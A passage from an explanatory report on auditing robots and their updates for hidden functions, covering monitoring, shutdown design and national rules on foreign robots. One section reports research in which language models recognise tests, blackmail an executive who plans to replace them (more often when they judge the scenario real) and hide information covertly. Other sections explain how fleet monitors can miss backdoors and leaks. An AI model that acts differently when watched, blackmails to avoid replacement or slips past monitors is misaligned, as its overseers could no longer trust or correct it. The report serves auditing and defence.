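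One part of this defence, Newag's suggestion that the researchers might have caused the trouble by altering the software, is weak. Woźniak quotes the company's own lawsuit as stating that they installed no modified software. Someone else could still have added the locks earlier. Woźniak is openly critical of Newag, but he reports that Poland's national computer emergency team considered the researchers' findings credible. He also points to the driver's display, a separate system that apparently showed a copyright warning if a train moved after standing for more than 21 days. It is hard to see why an outsider would have put the same limit in both systems.

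Newag is suing SPS and members of Dragon Sector for more than 6.4 million złoty in Warsaw, over copyright and unfair competition, and for more than 5.1 million in Gdańsk, partly over its reputation, according to Spider's Web's *Polski producent pociągów pozywa hakerów. Firma ma tupet po tym co robiła* (2026). The two claims total about $3 million. Both cases were still running in May 2026, with no reported ruling on whether Newag built in the locks or whether the researchers broke the law. In the only known decision, the Warsaw judge refused Newag's request to close the trial to the public.

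The copyright argument matters to anyone who audits robots without the maker's consent. The European Union's highest court has ruled that a lawful buyer of a program may decompile it to correct errors. Newag argues that the ruling doesn't apply, because changing a setting is not a repair and the railway never had a licence for the control software. Auditors should make sure they have the legal right to read a robot's firmware before they buy the robot, because a lawsuit may take years even if they win.

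### Tests that look like ordinary use

An auditor can make a test harder for a robot to recognise by using one that is already at work. A hotel's robot, for example, has months of ordinary history, a normal customer account and a familiar lobby in view. The auditor can have a receptionist give it conflicting orders or tell it to stop, and record its movements with the hotel's existing cameras. The operator has to agree to the test, but the auditor doesn't have to tell the maker. Auditors should still run experiments with knives or hot liquids in a laboratory, because hotel guests have not agreed to take part.

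The auditor should then compare the hotel's records with the laboratory's for the same task and software version. Suppose a robot stops within half a second in all 200 laboratory trials but in only 188 of 200 in the hotel. If the setting made no difference, all twelve slow stops would fall in the hotel only about once in 5,000 times. The difference is almost certainly real, but a crowded Wi-Fi network or a thick carpet might explain it. The auditor can lay the same carpet in the laboratory and slow the network there. If the robot still stops promptly, it becomes more plausible that it recognized the laboratory trials as tests.

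A robot with a lock like Newag's would behave the same in the hotel and the laboratory, because neither would trigger the lock. To find such a lock, the auditor has to include unusual but predictable events in the tests, such as a long period in storage, a visit to an independent repair shop or the installation of a part from another supplier.

At Volkswagen, engineers wrote the rule that recognised a test, but a capable AI model may learn to recognise one without anybody intending it. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) gave language models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked how likely each was to be a test. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and the human comparison group scored 0.92, on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

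Recognising a test matters only if the model then behaves differently. In *Agentic Misalignment*, Lynch, Wright and colleagues (2025) gave Claude Opus 4 control of a fictional company's email and the means to blackmail an executive who planned to replace it. They asked it to consider whether the situation was real. It blackmailed him in 55.1% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real and in 6.5% of the runs where it concluded that it was being tested. This difference alone doesn't show that the belief caused the behaviour, since the model might have called the situation a test in runs where it was going to behave well anyway.

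Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) provide stronger evidence in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They altered the models' written reasoning to add or remove remarks about being tested. The models took fewer covert actions, such as hiding information from their users, when the reasoning contained such remarks than when it did not.

All three experiments used language models working with text, and none involved a robot. A robot's model might recognise a simulation more easily, because simulated images often have cleaner surfaces and simpler lighting than real ones. A model that outputs only movements wouldn't need any idea of what a test is to behave differently in one, because training could link one kind of image to one kind of behaviour.

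The closest evidence from robots shows no sign of this so far. Sun and colleagues tested models on unsafe tasks in a simulator and on a physical robot. If the models had recognised the simulator and behaved better because of it, they should have refused clearly more often there, but they did not. However, the researchers were not testing for this, and they used fewer models on the physical robot.

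Before using a test, an auditor can measure how easily a robot could recognise it by training a small image classifier to tell the test's camera recordings from recordings of ordinary work. If the classifier is right 99% of the time, the robot's much larger model could probably learn to tell them apart too. The auditor can then add clutter, change the lighting or replay real recordings until the classifier does little better than chance. The robot could also recognise a test from the clock, the location or the order of the tasks, so the auditor needs to check and adjust those too.

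## Updates, monitoring and shutdown after the audit

An audit describes the software the robots were running when the auditor examined them. The next over-the-air update can replace the firmware, the AI model or both, and the audit then describes software that no robot uses any more. A 10-gigabit-per-second connection can deliver a 4-gigabyte update to 10,000 robots, 40 terabytes in total, in about nine hours. If the maker releases an update every thirty days, a three-month audit is three versions out of date when it ends.

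Even an honest maker's update can change robots in ways their owner can't detect. The Body Problem's *Designed In* describes a hypothetical logistics company with 300 robots that receives a properly authenticated update from a reputable maker. Grasping improves by 4% in the maker's tests, but the company has no way to tell whether the robots also become 12% slower in certain aisles. The maker can't list every change that the retraining caused either. The essay concludes that a duty to disclose changes isn't enough, and that owners should be able to verify a robot's software, confirm that nobody has altered it without their consent, and run the robot offline. However, an operator who refuses every update keeps any flaws that researchers later discover in the audited version.

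### Controlling what reaches the robot

The basic protection for updates is a digital signature. The maker hashes the update and signs the hash with a private key. The robot holds the matching public key in its start-up firmware and rejects any file whose signature doesn't match. This stops a criminal who alters the file in transit. But an update can be harmful even if the maker signed it. In 2020, attackers inserted malicious code into an update for SolarWinds' network software before the company signed it, so the signature was valid, and up to 18,000 customers installed the update.

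An old update with a known flaw still has a valid signature, so the robot should refuse versions older than its current one. But then the operator can't go back to the audited version if the new one is worse. The robot could also require a second signature, from the operator or an auditor, so that someone who stole only the maker's key couldn't install an update. This adds little protection if the second signer approves every update without reading it.

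A maker can still sign a special version and send it to one customer, but a public log can expose this. The maker enters the hash of every release in a list that anyone can read and nobody can edit unnoticed, and the robot refuses any version that isn't listed. The log's software repeatedly combines the hashes in pairs until one hash represents the whole list, so proving that a version is among a million entries takes only about 20 hashes. If the maker prepared a separate version for one police force, an extra entry would appear in the log and an auditor could ask what it was for.

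The log works only if somebody reads it and independent observers compare copies, in case its operator shows different lists to different people. You also can't tell from a hash what the software does. A maker that can change a robot's behaviour through a command from the cloud may not need to release a new version.

Attestation is a cryptographic proof from a device of which software it is running, whereas a log lists what the maker released. As the robot starts, each program hashes the next one before starting it. A security chip combines these hashes in order by replacing its stored value m with H(m, h) for each new hash h, where H is the hash function. The operator sends the robot a random number, and the chip signs it together with the final value so that the robot can't replay an old answer. If the value matches that of the audited version, the robot started with the audited software.

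Attestation can miss an attacker who breaks in after start-up, because the chip records its hashes during start-up. It also covers only what the start-up programs hash, which may leave out the joint controllers, the modem and the AI model. Hashing the model is practical, since a model with seven billion two-byte weights takes up 14 gigabytes and would add 14 seconds to start-up on a computer that hashes a gigabyte a second. A dishonest maker that controls the chip's keys is a harder problem, because it could produce false attestations. The robot's attestation also can't cover a model that runs in the cloud.

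An update may be faulty even when everyone knows which version is running. The maker can limit the damage by sending it to a test group before the rest of the fleet. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike skipped this step and sent a faulty file to its customers all at once. It withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but about 8.5 million Windows computers had crashed.

A test group finds common faults quickly but will probably miss rare ones. If 100 robots run for three hours a day for a week without a serious event, then by the 3/n rule a fleet of 10,000 could still have up to about 43 such events a day. The trial would also miss any hidden function set to activate after it ends. If the update repairs a flaw that criminals are already using, delaying it for the trial leaves the other 9,900 robots exposed.

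The most restrictive option is to accept updates by cable only. If the robot's hardware or start-up firmware enforces this rule, nobody can change the whole fleet from one server in a night. At 20 minutes per robot, updating 10,000 robots takes 3,333 hours of labour, or about 21 working days for a team of twenty, without counting travel. That may be acceptable in a few large warehouses but not in 10,000 homes. A technician with an infected laptop can still carry a malicious update from robot to robot, so updates sent by cable need signatures too.

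### The Yutong buses in a Norwegian mine

Operators of electric buses have already had to choose among these remedies. Ruter, the public transport company for the Oslo area, tested whether anyone could spy through its buses or interfere with them remotely. It put a new bus from the Chinese maker Yutong and a three-year-old bus from the Dutch maker VDL in a disused mine, where the rock blocked outside signals. Ruter released the results on 28 October 2025, according to Nahverkehrs-praxis' *Norway stages European ‘Cyberbus-Gate’*.

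The buses' cameras had no internet connection, so they could not send pictures out. However, Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* states that Yutong had direct access to each of its buses for updates and diagnostics. A mobile connection through a Romanian SIM card gave access to the system that controls the battery and power supply, so in theory Yutong could stop a bus or make it unusable. Thubron's *Europe fears Chinese EV buses on its roads could be shut down* notes that Ruter did not claim to have evidence that Yutong had tried this. Experts also found flaws in a Chinese update platform that Yutong used, and an outsider might have exploited them. Ruter says the flaws have since been dealt with.

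The VDL bus had no wireless updates, and ScandAsia reports that changing its software requires a physical connection. Norway's bus employers' association objected on transport.no (2025) that Ruter had compared a new Chinese bus with an old European one, and that a new European bus would have contained many of the same components. The objection is fair, so the test can't show that Chinese buses are worse than European ones. But if new European buses have the same kind of connection, the problem of remote access extends beyond Chinese buses.

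Yutong said its European vehicles do not support remote control of acceleration, steering or braking, according to routeone's *Yutong and Pelican respond to electric vehicle cybersecurity reports* (2025). This is compatible with Ruter's finding, which concerned the power supply. But the company has also called a remote shutdown technically impossible, according to The Straits Times' *China’s bus giant Yutong wants to win the world over*, and this contradicts Ruter. Ruter describes a theoretical route and doesn't report stopping a bus through it, so a demonstration that a remote shutdown is or isn't possible would be stronger evidence than these statements.

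Yutong's British dealer, Pelican, said that over-the-air updates are not available in the UK and that its staff install updates in person, after the operator gives written permission. Pelican introduced this procedure in 2025. An auditor would still have to test whether one of Yutong's buses in the UK would accept a wireless update. Yutong also cited its compliance with UN Regulations 155 and 156, which cover vehicle cybersecurity and software updates. Compliance is evidence that a maker manages its access to vehicles carefully, but a compliant maker can still have that access.

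Ruter decided to keep the buses and control their connection. Because the Yutong bus had only one route to its critical systems, Ruter could isolate the bus easily. It began introducing firewalls, stricter requirements for future purchases, and a way to hold incoming signals so that its staff could inspect updates before they reached a bus. Ruter expects later buses, with more integrated systems, to be harder to secure. A humanoid with Wi-Fi, Bluetooth and a modem already has at least three routes in. If the maker encrypts its updates, the operator can delay them but not read them.

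### What other countries did

Denmark's largest public transport company, Movia, had 469 Chinese-made electric buses, 262 of them from Yutong, according to Sustainable Bus' *Denmark examines potential cybersecurity gap in Chinese-made electric buses, The Guardian reports*. Movia commissioned a review from the consultancy EY, which found real but manageable risks and no evidence that Chinese buses were generally less secure. Bussmagasinet's *Elbussar cybersäkra men risker finns* (2026) reports that Movia will demand more openness about remote access and updates, fast reporting of incidents, and a way to disable functions, for example by removing the SIM card. Movia had calculated that avoiding Chinese buses would cost an extra 13 to 26 million kroner a year (roughly $2 million to $4 million), which gave it a financial reason to prefer these measures to changing supplier.

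Britain also investigated. DonanımHaber's *İngiltere’de Çinli elektrikli otobüs krizi* reports second-hand that the country's National Cyber Security Centre concluded a remote shutdown was technically possible but found no evidence that anyone had attempted one, and that the government planned no ban. Singapore's transport authority said its existing Yutong buses support neither wireless updates nor remote control, and the country is adding 100 more.

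Norway has moved towards limiting its dependence on such buses. Samferdselsdepartementet's *Forslag til endring i forskrift om utslippskrav til kjøretøy ved offentlig anskaffelse* (2026), a consultation paper from the transport ministry, warns that without new measures, about 60% of Norway's buses could by 2033 come from countries with which it has no security cooperation. The ministry wants operators to buy from several makers and to get a substantial share of their buses from other countries. It also proposes an exception to the zero-emission rule for city buses where security requires it. Comments are due by 19 November 2026, according to Tu.no's *Frykter at utenlandske busser kan true norsk sikkerhet* (2026).

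The ministry considers it unlikely that Chinese actors would attack their own country's vehicle brands, and says the weakness affects modern buses of all kinds. Its argument is based on how many buses one attack or one interruption in the supply of parts could stop. Buying from several makers reduces that number even if nobody can find the flaws in the software. A hospital could do the same by dividing its work between two robot models, although the auditor would then have twice as much software to examine.

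### Repair, surveillance and stopping through one connection

The Yutong bus was easy to isolate because it had a single connection, but cutting that connection also has drawbacks. Some Finnish operators have disconnected their Yutong buses from the network. MTV Uutiset's *Suomeen on ostettu Kiinasta paljon sähköbusseja, joissa on "tappokytkin"* reports that they lose remote diagnostics as a result, which may affect repairs under warranty. Pelican claims that unplugging the SIM card does not affect how a bus drives. That may be true, but a disconnected bus can drive normally while nobody receives early warning of a failing battery.

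Suppose a humanoid robot falls over in a hotel. To repair the fault remotely, the maker requests the joint readings and ten seconds of video, sends a corrected program, and orders the robot to stay seated until the program is installed. The maker could use the same three powers to watch guests, add a hidden function or disable the hotel's robots during a dispute. An auditor can't distinguish the repair service from a means of surveillance and sabotage by examining the connection alone.

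An operator can separate some of these powers by putting its own gateway between the robot and the internet. The gateway could let small diagnostic reports out, block video unless staff approve it, and hold updates for inspection. The gateway can't read encrypted reports, so the operator should ask for reports that it can read. A second modem inside the robot would bypass the gateway. Breivik and Tjomsland (2026), in *ITS Norway mener*, argue that adding or removing one SIM card does not solve the security problem. Tjomsland worked on the project behind the mine test.

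Some makers avoid part of the problem by design. The Body Problem gives the example of Matic, a Californian company whose home robots handle perception, navigation and decision-making on board and keep their maps in the home. The robots still depend on Matic if they connect for updates.

### Watching a fleet at work

For each robot, the operator should log the software version, the attestation result, every order and who gave it, every stop, the motor currents, and the destination and size of each transmission. This takes little storage. At one kilobyte a second, 10,000 robots each running three hours a day would produce 108 gigabytes a day. Video at 2 megabits a second would produce 27 terabytes a day and would also be surveillance, so the fleet log should normally leave it out.

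If the maker keeps the logs, it can compare robots across the whole fleet, but it could also delete evidence against itself. A hotel with three robots has no such motive, but it has too few machines to compare. An independent body could collect logs from many operators, but it would then hold records of movements inside thousands of buildings. As a compromise, the operator could keep the full log and send the independent body only daily totals and a hash that would reveal any later editing. Neither the totals nor the hash helps if the robot writes false entries, so the operator should also check the log against instruments outside the robot, such as the network gateway and the charger's electricity meter.

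To find one suspicious robot, the monitoring software compares it with others that do the same job on the same version. If x is a robot's reading, m the group's average and s the standard deviation, a measure of the usual spread, the robot's score is:

z = (x − m) / s

Suppose the robots in a group upload an average of 40 megabytes a day, with a standard deviation of 5. A robot that uploads 70 megabytes is 6 standard deviations above the average and is worth inspecting in person. The extra 30 megabytes could hold two minutes of compressed video.

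Comparing robots with one another can't detect a change that affects them all equally, such as a hidden function in an update or a shared error. If an update makes every robot upload 30 megabytes more, the average rises from 40 to 70 megabytes, but each robot's score relative to that average stays the same and no alarm goes off. The operator therefore also has to compare the fleet with its own past and with a small group that stays on the audited version. Even those comparisons fail if the maker built the function in from the beginning, because the extra traffic was already part of the baseline.

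A lower alarm threshold catches smaller leaks but causes more false alarms. With 20 readings a day from each of 10,000 robots, a threshold of 3 standard deviations would cause about 540 false alarms a day if the readings were independent and followed a bell curve. A threshold of 5 would cause about one every nine days, but a robot that leaked only 10 extra megabytes a day, or 40 seconds of video, would fall well short of that. Averaging over a month shrinks random variation by a factor of √30, so the same leak stands out by about 11 standard deviations, but by then the robot has sent out 20 minutes of video.

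### An AI auditor for the fleet

Kellen Betts, in *Below the Threshold*, proposes a system called Argus to find compromises too subtle to trigger such alarms, such as a robot that does its job but takes routes through a sensitive area or passes people a few centimetres closer than it should. One program would learn normal movement and telemetry and score each robot for deviations. An AI agent would then choose which robots to investigate and give them physical tests, such as an unusual path to follow, before deciding whether the deviation was harmless.

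The division of labour makes sense for very large fleets. Amazon has more than a million warehouse robots. If a detector wrongly flagged 0.1% of them each day and a person spent ten minutes checking each one, the checks would take about 167 hours of work a day. Betts also plans to plant compromises in a simulated fleet and count how many Argus catches, which would give it a measured detection rate, something most security products lack.

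Argus is still a plan with no results, and the evidence Betts offers for it is weak. He cites an Anthropic study in which auditing agents found hidden motivations in language models in 12% to 15% of cases, compared with less than 3% for agents without the same equipment. He credits the improvement to how the audit was organised, but by his own description the study used that arrangement to evaluate a tool that describes a language model's internal activity in words. Argus would not include that tool, so the improvement may not carry over to robots. Even a 15% detection rate would miss 85 of every 100 compromises.

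If every robot already had a hidden function while Argus was learning, Argus would also learn to treat that function as normal. The agent's tests might still trigger it by chance. Letting an AI agent order unusual movements also creates a new risk, because anyone who took over the agent could move the robots. An operator that tried such a system should limit the agent to a short list of safe tests in an area without people.

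### Stopping the robots

Monitoring is useful only if someone can act on an alarm. A legged robot falls when its power is cut, so it is safer to have it put down what it is holding and crouch or sit first. This takes a second or two and depends on the balance software, which may be what has failed. A separate safety controller should therefore start a timer when it receives the stop signal and cut the power when the time runs out, even if the robot is still standing. The auditor should test this on stairs and while the robot carries a full tray, when a fall could hurt someone.

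The table compares three ways to give the stop signal, assuming that the robot needs two seconds to sit.

| Method | What takes time | Delay | If the robot is offline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local button | 1 second to react, 3.6 seconds to walk five metres | about 7 seconds | Still works |
| Remote command | 5 minutes for two people to approve it, 1 second to send it | about 5 minutes | Waits until the robot reconnects |
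| Expiring permission | Each permission lasts 60 minutes, and the robot renews it every 10 | 50 to 60 minutes | Still works |

A button on the robot is the fastest way to shut it down when someone can reach it. A person walking at 1.4 metres a second can't catch a Unitree G1 moving away at 2, so a workplace also needs buttons on the walls or a wireless one that staff carry. Buttons don't help much with a whole fleet in private homes, because reaching every robot might take days.

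A remote command can stop thousands of robots in about five minutes, but it can't reach one in a basement without a signal. If 5% of a fleet of 10,000 is offline, 500 robots keep going, some perhaps for hours. A hijacker who controls a robot may also make it ignore the command. Anyone who steals the right to send the command can halt the entire fleet. Requiring two people to approve each command makes such theft harder, but it accounts for nearly all of the five-minute delay. An operator could let one person stop a single robot immediately and require two to stop a whole fleet.

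A robot with an expiring permission stops working unless it receives a fresh signed message in time. If a permission lasts T minutes and the robot renews it every R minutes, the first robot may stop T − R minutes after renewals end, and the last stops after T minutes. The fleet can therefore keep working through a network failure of up to T − R minutes. In the table's example, a failure of more than 50 minutes would begin to stop healthy robots. A 24-hour permission renewed hourly would let the fleet work for 23 hours without a network, but a dangerous robot might run for a full day after renewals end.

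The safety controller has to check the permission, using a clock that the main computer can't turn back. Otherwise an attacker who controls the main computer's software could remove the check or make one permission last forever. Whoever issues the permissions can also stop the fleet by withholding them. If the maker issues them, it has the same power that worried Ruter. The operator, the maker and an independent body could instead each hold a key, with any two keys needed to renew a permission, so that none of them could halt the fleet or keep it running alone.

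An operator can also switch off the chargers. A humanoid with a two-hour battery then stops within about two hours of continuous work, whatever its software does, unless it finds another socket or someone swaps the battery. This is too slow to protect a person in the robot's way, but it works against a fleet that ignores commands, and the operator doesn't need the maker's cooperation.

The operator should rehearse each shutdown method and record how long the last robot takes to stop, rather than the average time. If 490 of 500 robots sit down within five seconds of a remote command but ten are still walking an hour later, staff need to find those ten and learn why they didn't stop before relying on the command in an emergency.

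## Deciding whether the robots may be sold and used

An audit can end without a clear answer. Suppose an auditor has found a modem that nothing seems to use, has tested one version of the AI model without triggering any hidden behavior, and has never seen the maker's servers. A regulator still has to decide whether shops may sell the robot, and a hospital has to decide whether to let it onto the wards. Waiting for proof that the robot is safe amounts to refusing it, because more testing may never provide that proof.

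### Four ways to decide

A regulator or buyer can refuse robots from certain countries, admit those that meet a standard, limit what robots can physically do, or admit them with conditions. Each choice makes sense only under certain assumptions about what an audit can find.

| Decision | Assumption about audits | How it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Exclude by origin | They find too little to clear a maker that a hostile government could compel | Equally flawed robots from other countries get in |
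| Certify against a standard | They can find every defect that matters, and the standard lists them all | A hidden function that no test covers passes |
| Limit capabilities | They can measure a robot's body but can't rule out hidden functions | The robot becomes less useful, or an update lifts the limit |
| Admit with conditions | They find some faults now, and monitoring finds the rest before they do much harm | The harm comes suddenly, or nobody enforces the conditions |

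The choice often depends more on the size of the possible loss than on the audit. Suppose a ministry would save $200,000 a year by using 40 robots. After an audit, it still puts the chance of a hidden function at 4%, and the chance that someone would use the function in a given year at 10%. If that would cost $100 million, the expected annual loss is:

0.04 × 0.1 × $100,000,000 = $400,000

The ministry should refuse the robots on these terms. A second audit that can detect half of all hidden functions would, if it found none, lower the 4% to about 2% and the expected loss to about $204,000, which is still slightly more than the savings. Keeping the robots out of offices where staff handle secrets might reduce the possible loss to $20 million. The expected loss would then be $80,000 without further auditing, and the ministry could accept the robots. A real ministry would have trouble estimating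 these numbers, but it usually knows which rooms most need protection.

### The American decision of July 2026

The United States chose to exclude robots by origin, but it exempts makers that accept conditions. On 28 July 2026 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates radio equipment, added "foreign-produced advanced robotic devices" to its Covered List of equipment that poses an unacceptable security risk. Most electronic devices need FCC authorisation before anyone may import or sell them in the country, and equipment on the list can't get it. A group of agencies convened by the White House made the security judgement and sent it to the FCC on 27 July, and the law then required the FCC to update the list (FCC, 2026).

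According to the law firm Sidley's *FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026), the listing covers robots that move on the ground, operate at a distance from a person and weigh more than 4.4 pounds (2 kilograms), including any dock. To be covered, a robot must also have a sensor, controlling software and a network connection of at least 200 kilobits a second. The definition excludes drones, road vehicles, medical devices and fixed industrial arms. The law firm K&L Gates' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026) describes FCC guidance confirming that the definition includes robot vacuum cleaners and lawn mowers.

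Any humanoid with Wi-Fi meets this definition, but connection speed is a poor measure of risk. A robot limited to 100 kilobits a second would not be listed, yet it could still send a 100-kilobyte photograph every eight seconds.

A robot counts as foreign-produced unless it passes a test from the Buy American Act, a law on government purchasing. The maker must manufacture the robot in the United States, and American components must account for more than 65% of the total component cost. Suppose a humanoid assembled in Texas has $8,000 worth of American components and $4,000 worth of Chinese ones. The American share is about 67%, so the robot is not on the list. The threshold rises to 75% in 2029, according to Sidley (K&L Gates gives 70%), and an identical robot would then fail.

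This test measures cost, which has little to do with security. If the robot's cellular modem costs $30, it makes up 0.25% of the component cost, so replacing a suspicious modem with a trusted one barely helps the maker pass. The rule may also have a large gap. Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* (2026) states that the component test does not apply to commercially available off-the-shelf products. If so, a factory in Texas might assemble humanoids entirely from Chinese parts and sell them as American. However, K&L Gates, citing the FCC's FAQ, says that a robot qualifies only if it passes the 65% test.

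### What the agencies had examined

The agencies relied partly on published research about particular robots. K&L Gates lists three incidents from the determination. One is a flaw, found in early 2026, that gave outsiders access to the cameras, microphones and home maps of thousands of household robots, reportedly as many as 7,000. The other two are the remote-access service in Unitree's Go1 and the Bluetooth flaws that allowed one Unitree robot to attack another.

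These incidents are good evidence that connected robots can be dangerous, but much weaker evidence about the robots of hundreds of other makers. The listing covers a Swedish lawn mower as well as a Chinese humanoid. Neither K&L Gates nor Sidley mentions a government laboratory that took a robot apart, or any comparison between foreign and American models. The agencies may have done secret tests, but their public case relies on other people's findings about a few products.

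The agencies also argued that dependence on foreign robots is itself a supply-chain risk, because a foreign government could cut off robots and parts that American industry relied on. No examination of a robot could refute this argument, since even a perfectly secure Chinese humanoid would carry the risk. The FCC (2026) stated in a fact sheet published the same day that the decision does not affect what federal agencies buy or use, which is odd if the main fear is spying.

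### Robots already authorised

The listing applies only to new models. Companies may still import and sell models that the FCC authorised before 28 July, and owners may keep using them. An authorised robot with well-known flaws can therefore stay on sale, while a better-protected successor needs an exemption.

The decision could also have stopped repairs to the older models. Sidley explains that under rules from December 2025, a company may not modify authorised equipment once it is on the Covered List, even to install a security patch. On the day of the listing, the FCC's engineering office waived this ban for software and firmware updates that reduce harm to American consumers. The waiver lasts at least until 1 January 2029 and does not cover hardware changes.

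If the FCC lets the waiver expire, someone who buys an authorised robot in mid-2028 may get only six months of security updates. Until the waiver expires, the maker keeps its connection to every robot it has sold. The agencies fear this connection, but closing it would leave known flaws unrepaired. Neither law firm describes a requirement that an outsider examine updates before robots receive them.

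### Conditional approval

A foreign maker can still sell a new model if the Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, grants it a conditional approval. The maker must apply by 1 January 2028. It must disclose its owners, list the components and submit a plan to move production to the United States, with figures for jobs, factory space and investment. It must then report its progress every quarter.

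According to Morrison Foerster, the department considers the product's security, the resilience of its supply chain and the maker's commitment to American manufacturing. A maker that depends heavily on China is very unlikely to succeed, whatever it promises. K&L Gates considers the process closer to a manufacturing commitment than to a technical audit. The list of components would help an auditor look for undeclared chips, but an auditor could not use a plan to build a factory in Ohio to find a backdoor in the firmware.

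The first approvals went in September to Husqvarna, the Swedish maker of lawn mowers, and ANSCER Robotics, an Indian maker of warehouse robots, as the law firm Steptoe reported in *FCC Conditional Approvals For Advanced Robots Show A Path Forward For Manufacturers* (2026). Five more had followed by 26 October, according to Steptoe's *FCC Announces Further Covered List Conditional Approvals* (2026). Four of those went to American companies, including Matic, and one to T-Robotics of South Korea, which meant that none of the seven approvals had gone to a Chinese maker.

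T-Robotics received approval for its entire class of automated guided vehicles, which suggests that later models could enter without a new application. The first two approvals have no expiry date, but they depend on the company keeping to its production plan and on "updated vetting of the products". This vetting could provide a check on changes after sale if it includes new firmware and AI models, but Steptoe does not explain what it involves.

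The restrictions may still grow. On 28 October President Trump ordered trade negotiations over imported robots and said he might impose tariffs later, according to Steptoe's *Robotics Proclamation Adds Urgency To FCC Conditional Approval Planning* (2026). The FCC has also proposed requiring lists of hardware and software components, which would help auditors. Another FCC proposal would cut the number of foreign robots that a company may import for research from 4,000 to 40, according to K&L Gates. If the limit applied to audits, a laboratory could open at most 40 units of a model that was not yet on sale. Even if it inspected all 40 perfectly and found no alterations, it could conclude with 95% confidence only that no more than about 7% of the model's units had been altered.

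### The charge of protectionism

China's commerce ministry accused the United States of misusing national security to distort the market and called the listing unilateral protectionism, according to Dao Insights' *US blocks new foreign-made humanoid robots* (2026). AUVSI, a US trade association for uncrewed-vehicle makers, welcomed the listing and replied that the threat is "real and documented", as UC Today reported in *US Targets Chinese Humanoid Robots Over Hacking Fears*.

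Both claims have some support. Independent researchers documented the flaws in Unitree's robots long before the decision, so the government did not invent the danger. But a rule aimed only at that danger would not need a 65% cost test or a promise to hire American workers, and it would not treat Swedish and Chinese companies alike. These features make more sense as industrial policy, or as a response to dependence on foreign suppliers. AUVSI's members also stand to gain from weaker foreign competition, though the association may still be right about the flaws.

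The rule does not require any security checks for robots that count as American. A maker in California could use the same key for every robot, collect video without telling the owner or build in a backdoor, and the listing would not stop it. A flaw that lets a stranger take over a robot is just as dangerous when the robot is American. Police forces and armies might also trust American robots more, so a hidden loyalty to a domestic maker could do more harm.

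Congress has considered a more direct approach, though also only for foreign robots. In June 2026, John Moolenaar and other members of both parties introduced the GUARD Act. The Washington Times (2026) reported that it would require security agencies to begin a review of humanoid and four-legged robots from China and other countries. Testifying for AUVSI, Robbins (2026) supported the bill and also asked for public investment in American robotics. A review of individual models could distinguish careful foreign makers from careless ones, but only if someone carries it out.

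### The audit of DJI

Congress had already asked for such a review of drones. The defence act for 2025, which became law on 23 December 2024, gave security agencies one year to determine whether equipment from the Chinese drone makers DJI and Autel posed an unacceptable risk. If no agency did so in time, the FCC had to put the equipment on the Covered List. The law did not require anyone to take a drone apart, although people commonly called the review a security audit.

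No agency has published a technical audit of DJI's drones under this law. DJI repeatedly asked for one and complained in late 2025 that nobody had started. On 21 December 2025, two days before the deadline, an unnamed group of agencies issued a determination about foreign drones in general. The FCC acted on it the next day and listed essentially all foreign-produced drones and their critical components, as Wiley Rein's *In Unexpected First-of-Its-Kind Action, FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Uncrewed Aircraft Systems* describes. It also listed the DJI and Autel equipment named in the defence act. The result was a ban on new models from every foreign maker, although the demand had been for an audit of two companies and no audit of either had been made public.

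Morrison Foerster notes that within about two weeks the FCC exempted drones that the Department of War had already cleared and those that met the Buy American test. Pillsbury (2026), another law firm, describes a later proposal to stop the import and marketing of "military-grade" foreign drones that the FCC had previously approved. Buyers of foreign humanoids therefore cannot be sure that the present protection for authorised models will last.

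The law's default made an audit unlikely, because an agency that wanted DJI off the market could get that result by doing nothing instead of spending months on a technical examination. The opposite default, automatic approval after a year, would have given DJI a reason to stall. A law on humanoids could avoid both problems by naming the laboratory, giving it a budget and a minimum number of units to buy anonymously, and requiring it to publish a summary. If the laboratory missed its deadline, a temporary limit on sales would put some pressure on both sides.

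### China's standards and export licences

China has mostly used standards domestically. At the end of February 2026, a technical committee under the industry ministry published a system of standards for humanoids and embodied AI. Its six parts cover common foundations, computing, limbs and components, complete machines, applications, and safety and ethics. The system is a framework for writing detailed standards, so a robot can't pass or fail it. The compulsory ethics standard that the ministry proposed in December is at an even earlier stage.

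China's export controls are much more specific. From 29 December 2026, companies need a licence to export certain legged robots. IT之家's *商务部、海关总署对部分腿式机器人相关物项实施出口管制，12 月 29 日起实施* (2026) reproduces the official notice. A robot needs a licence if it meets any one of these thresholds:

| Property | Robots with feet | Robots with wheels on their legs |
|---|---|---|
| Weight with battery, at rated load | 80 kg or more | 80 kg or more |
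| Weight without battery, at rated load | 65 kg or more | 65 kg or more |
| Working temperature | 55 °C or above, or −30 °C or below | 55 °C or above, or −30 °C or below |
| Communications | Radio set or satellite link | Radio set or satellite link |
| Top speed | 20 km/h or more | 25 km/h or more |
| Range | 15 km or more | 25 km or more |
| Length of jump | 60 cm or more | 100 cm or more |
| Height it can climb | 30 cm or more | 80 cm or more |

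The notice excludes robots with one or two legs unless they can be joined together into a controlled robot. An ordinary two-legged humanoid therefore needs no licence as a machine, even if it weighs more than 80 kilograms. This fits UBTech's statement that the rules will not directly affect its business. The hardware thresholds appear aimed mainly at four-legged robots. News reports nonetheless presented the rules as a limit on humanoids, and The Straits Times' *China curbs humanoid robot exports over security concerns* (2026) states that they cover "bipedal" machines.

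The notice still covers humanoids through their software. It also controls operating systems, simulators, cloud platforms and training systems designed for any kind of legged robot, along with technology for dexterous hands and for many robots working together. It has no stated exception for robots that are already abroad. If the ministry treats an over-the-air update as an export, a Chinese maker might need a licence before it could send a fix to a humanoid in Paris.

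The ministry said the controlled items could be used for reconnaissance and bomb disposal, and that it would approve applications that met the requirements (Global Times, *China to impose export controls on certain legged robots*, 2026). The Straits Times calls the controls tit-for-tat. The timing supports that reading, but China could plausibly also be worried about military uses of large, fast robots.

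Chinese customs officers can check a robot's weight in minutes, which is much easier than looking for a backdoor. Speed and jumping are less reliable tests because they depend partly on software. A maker could ship a robot limited to 19 kilometres an hour and raise the limit with a software update after export.

### What European law requires

The European Union doesn't ban robots by origin. A maker from any country has to meet several laws, which take effect at different times.

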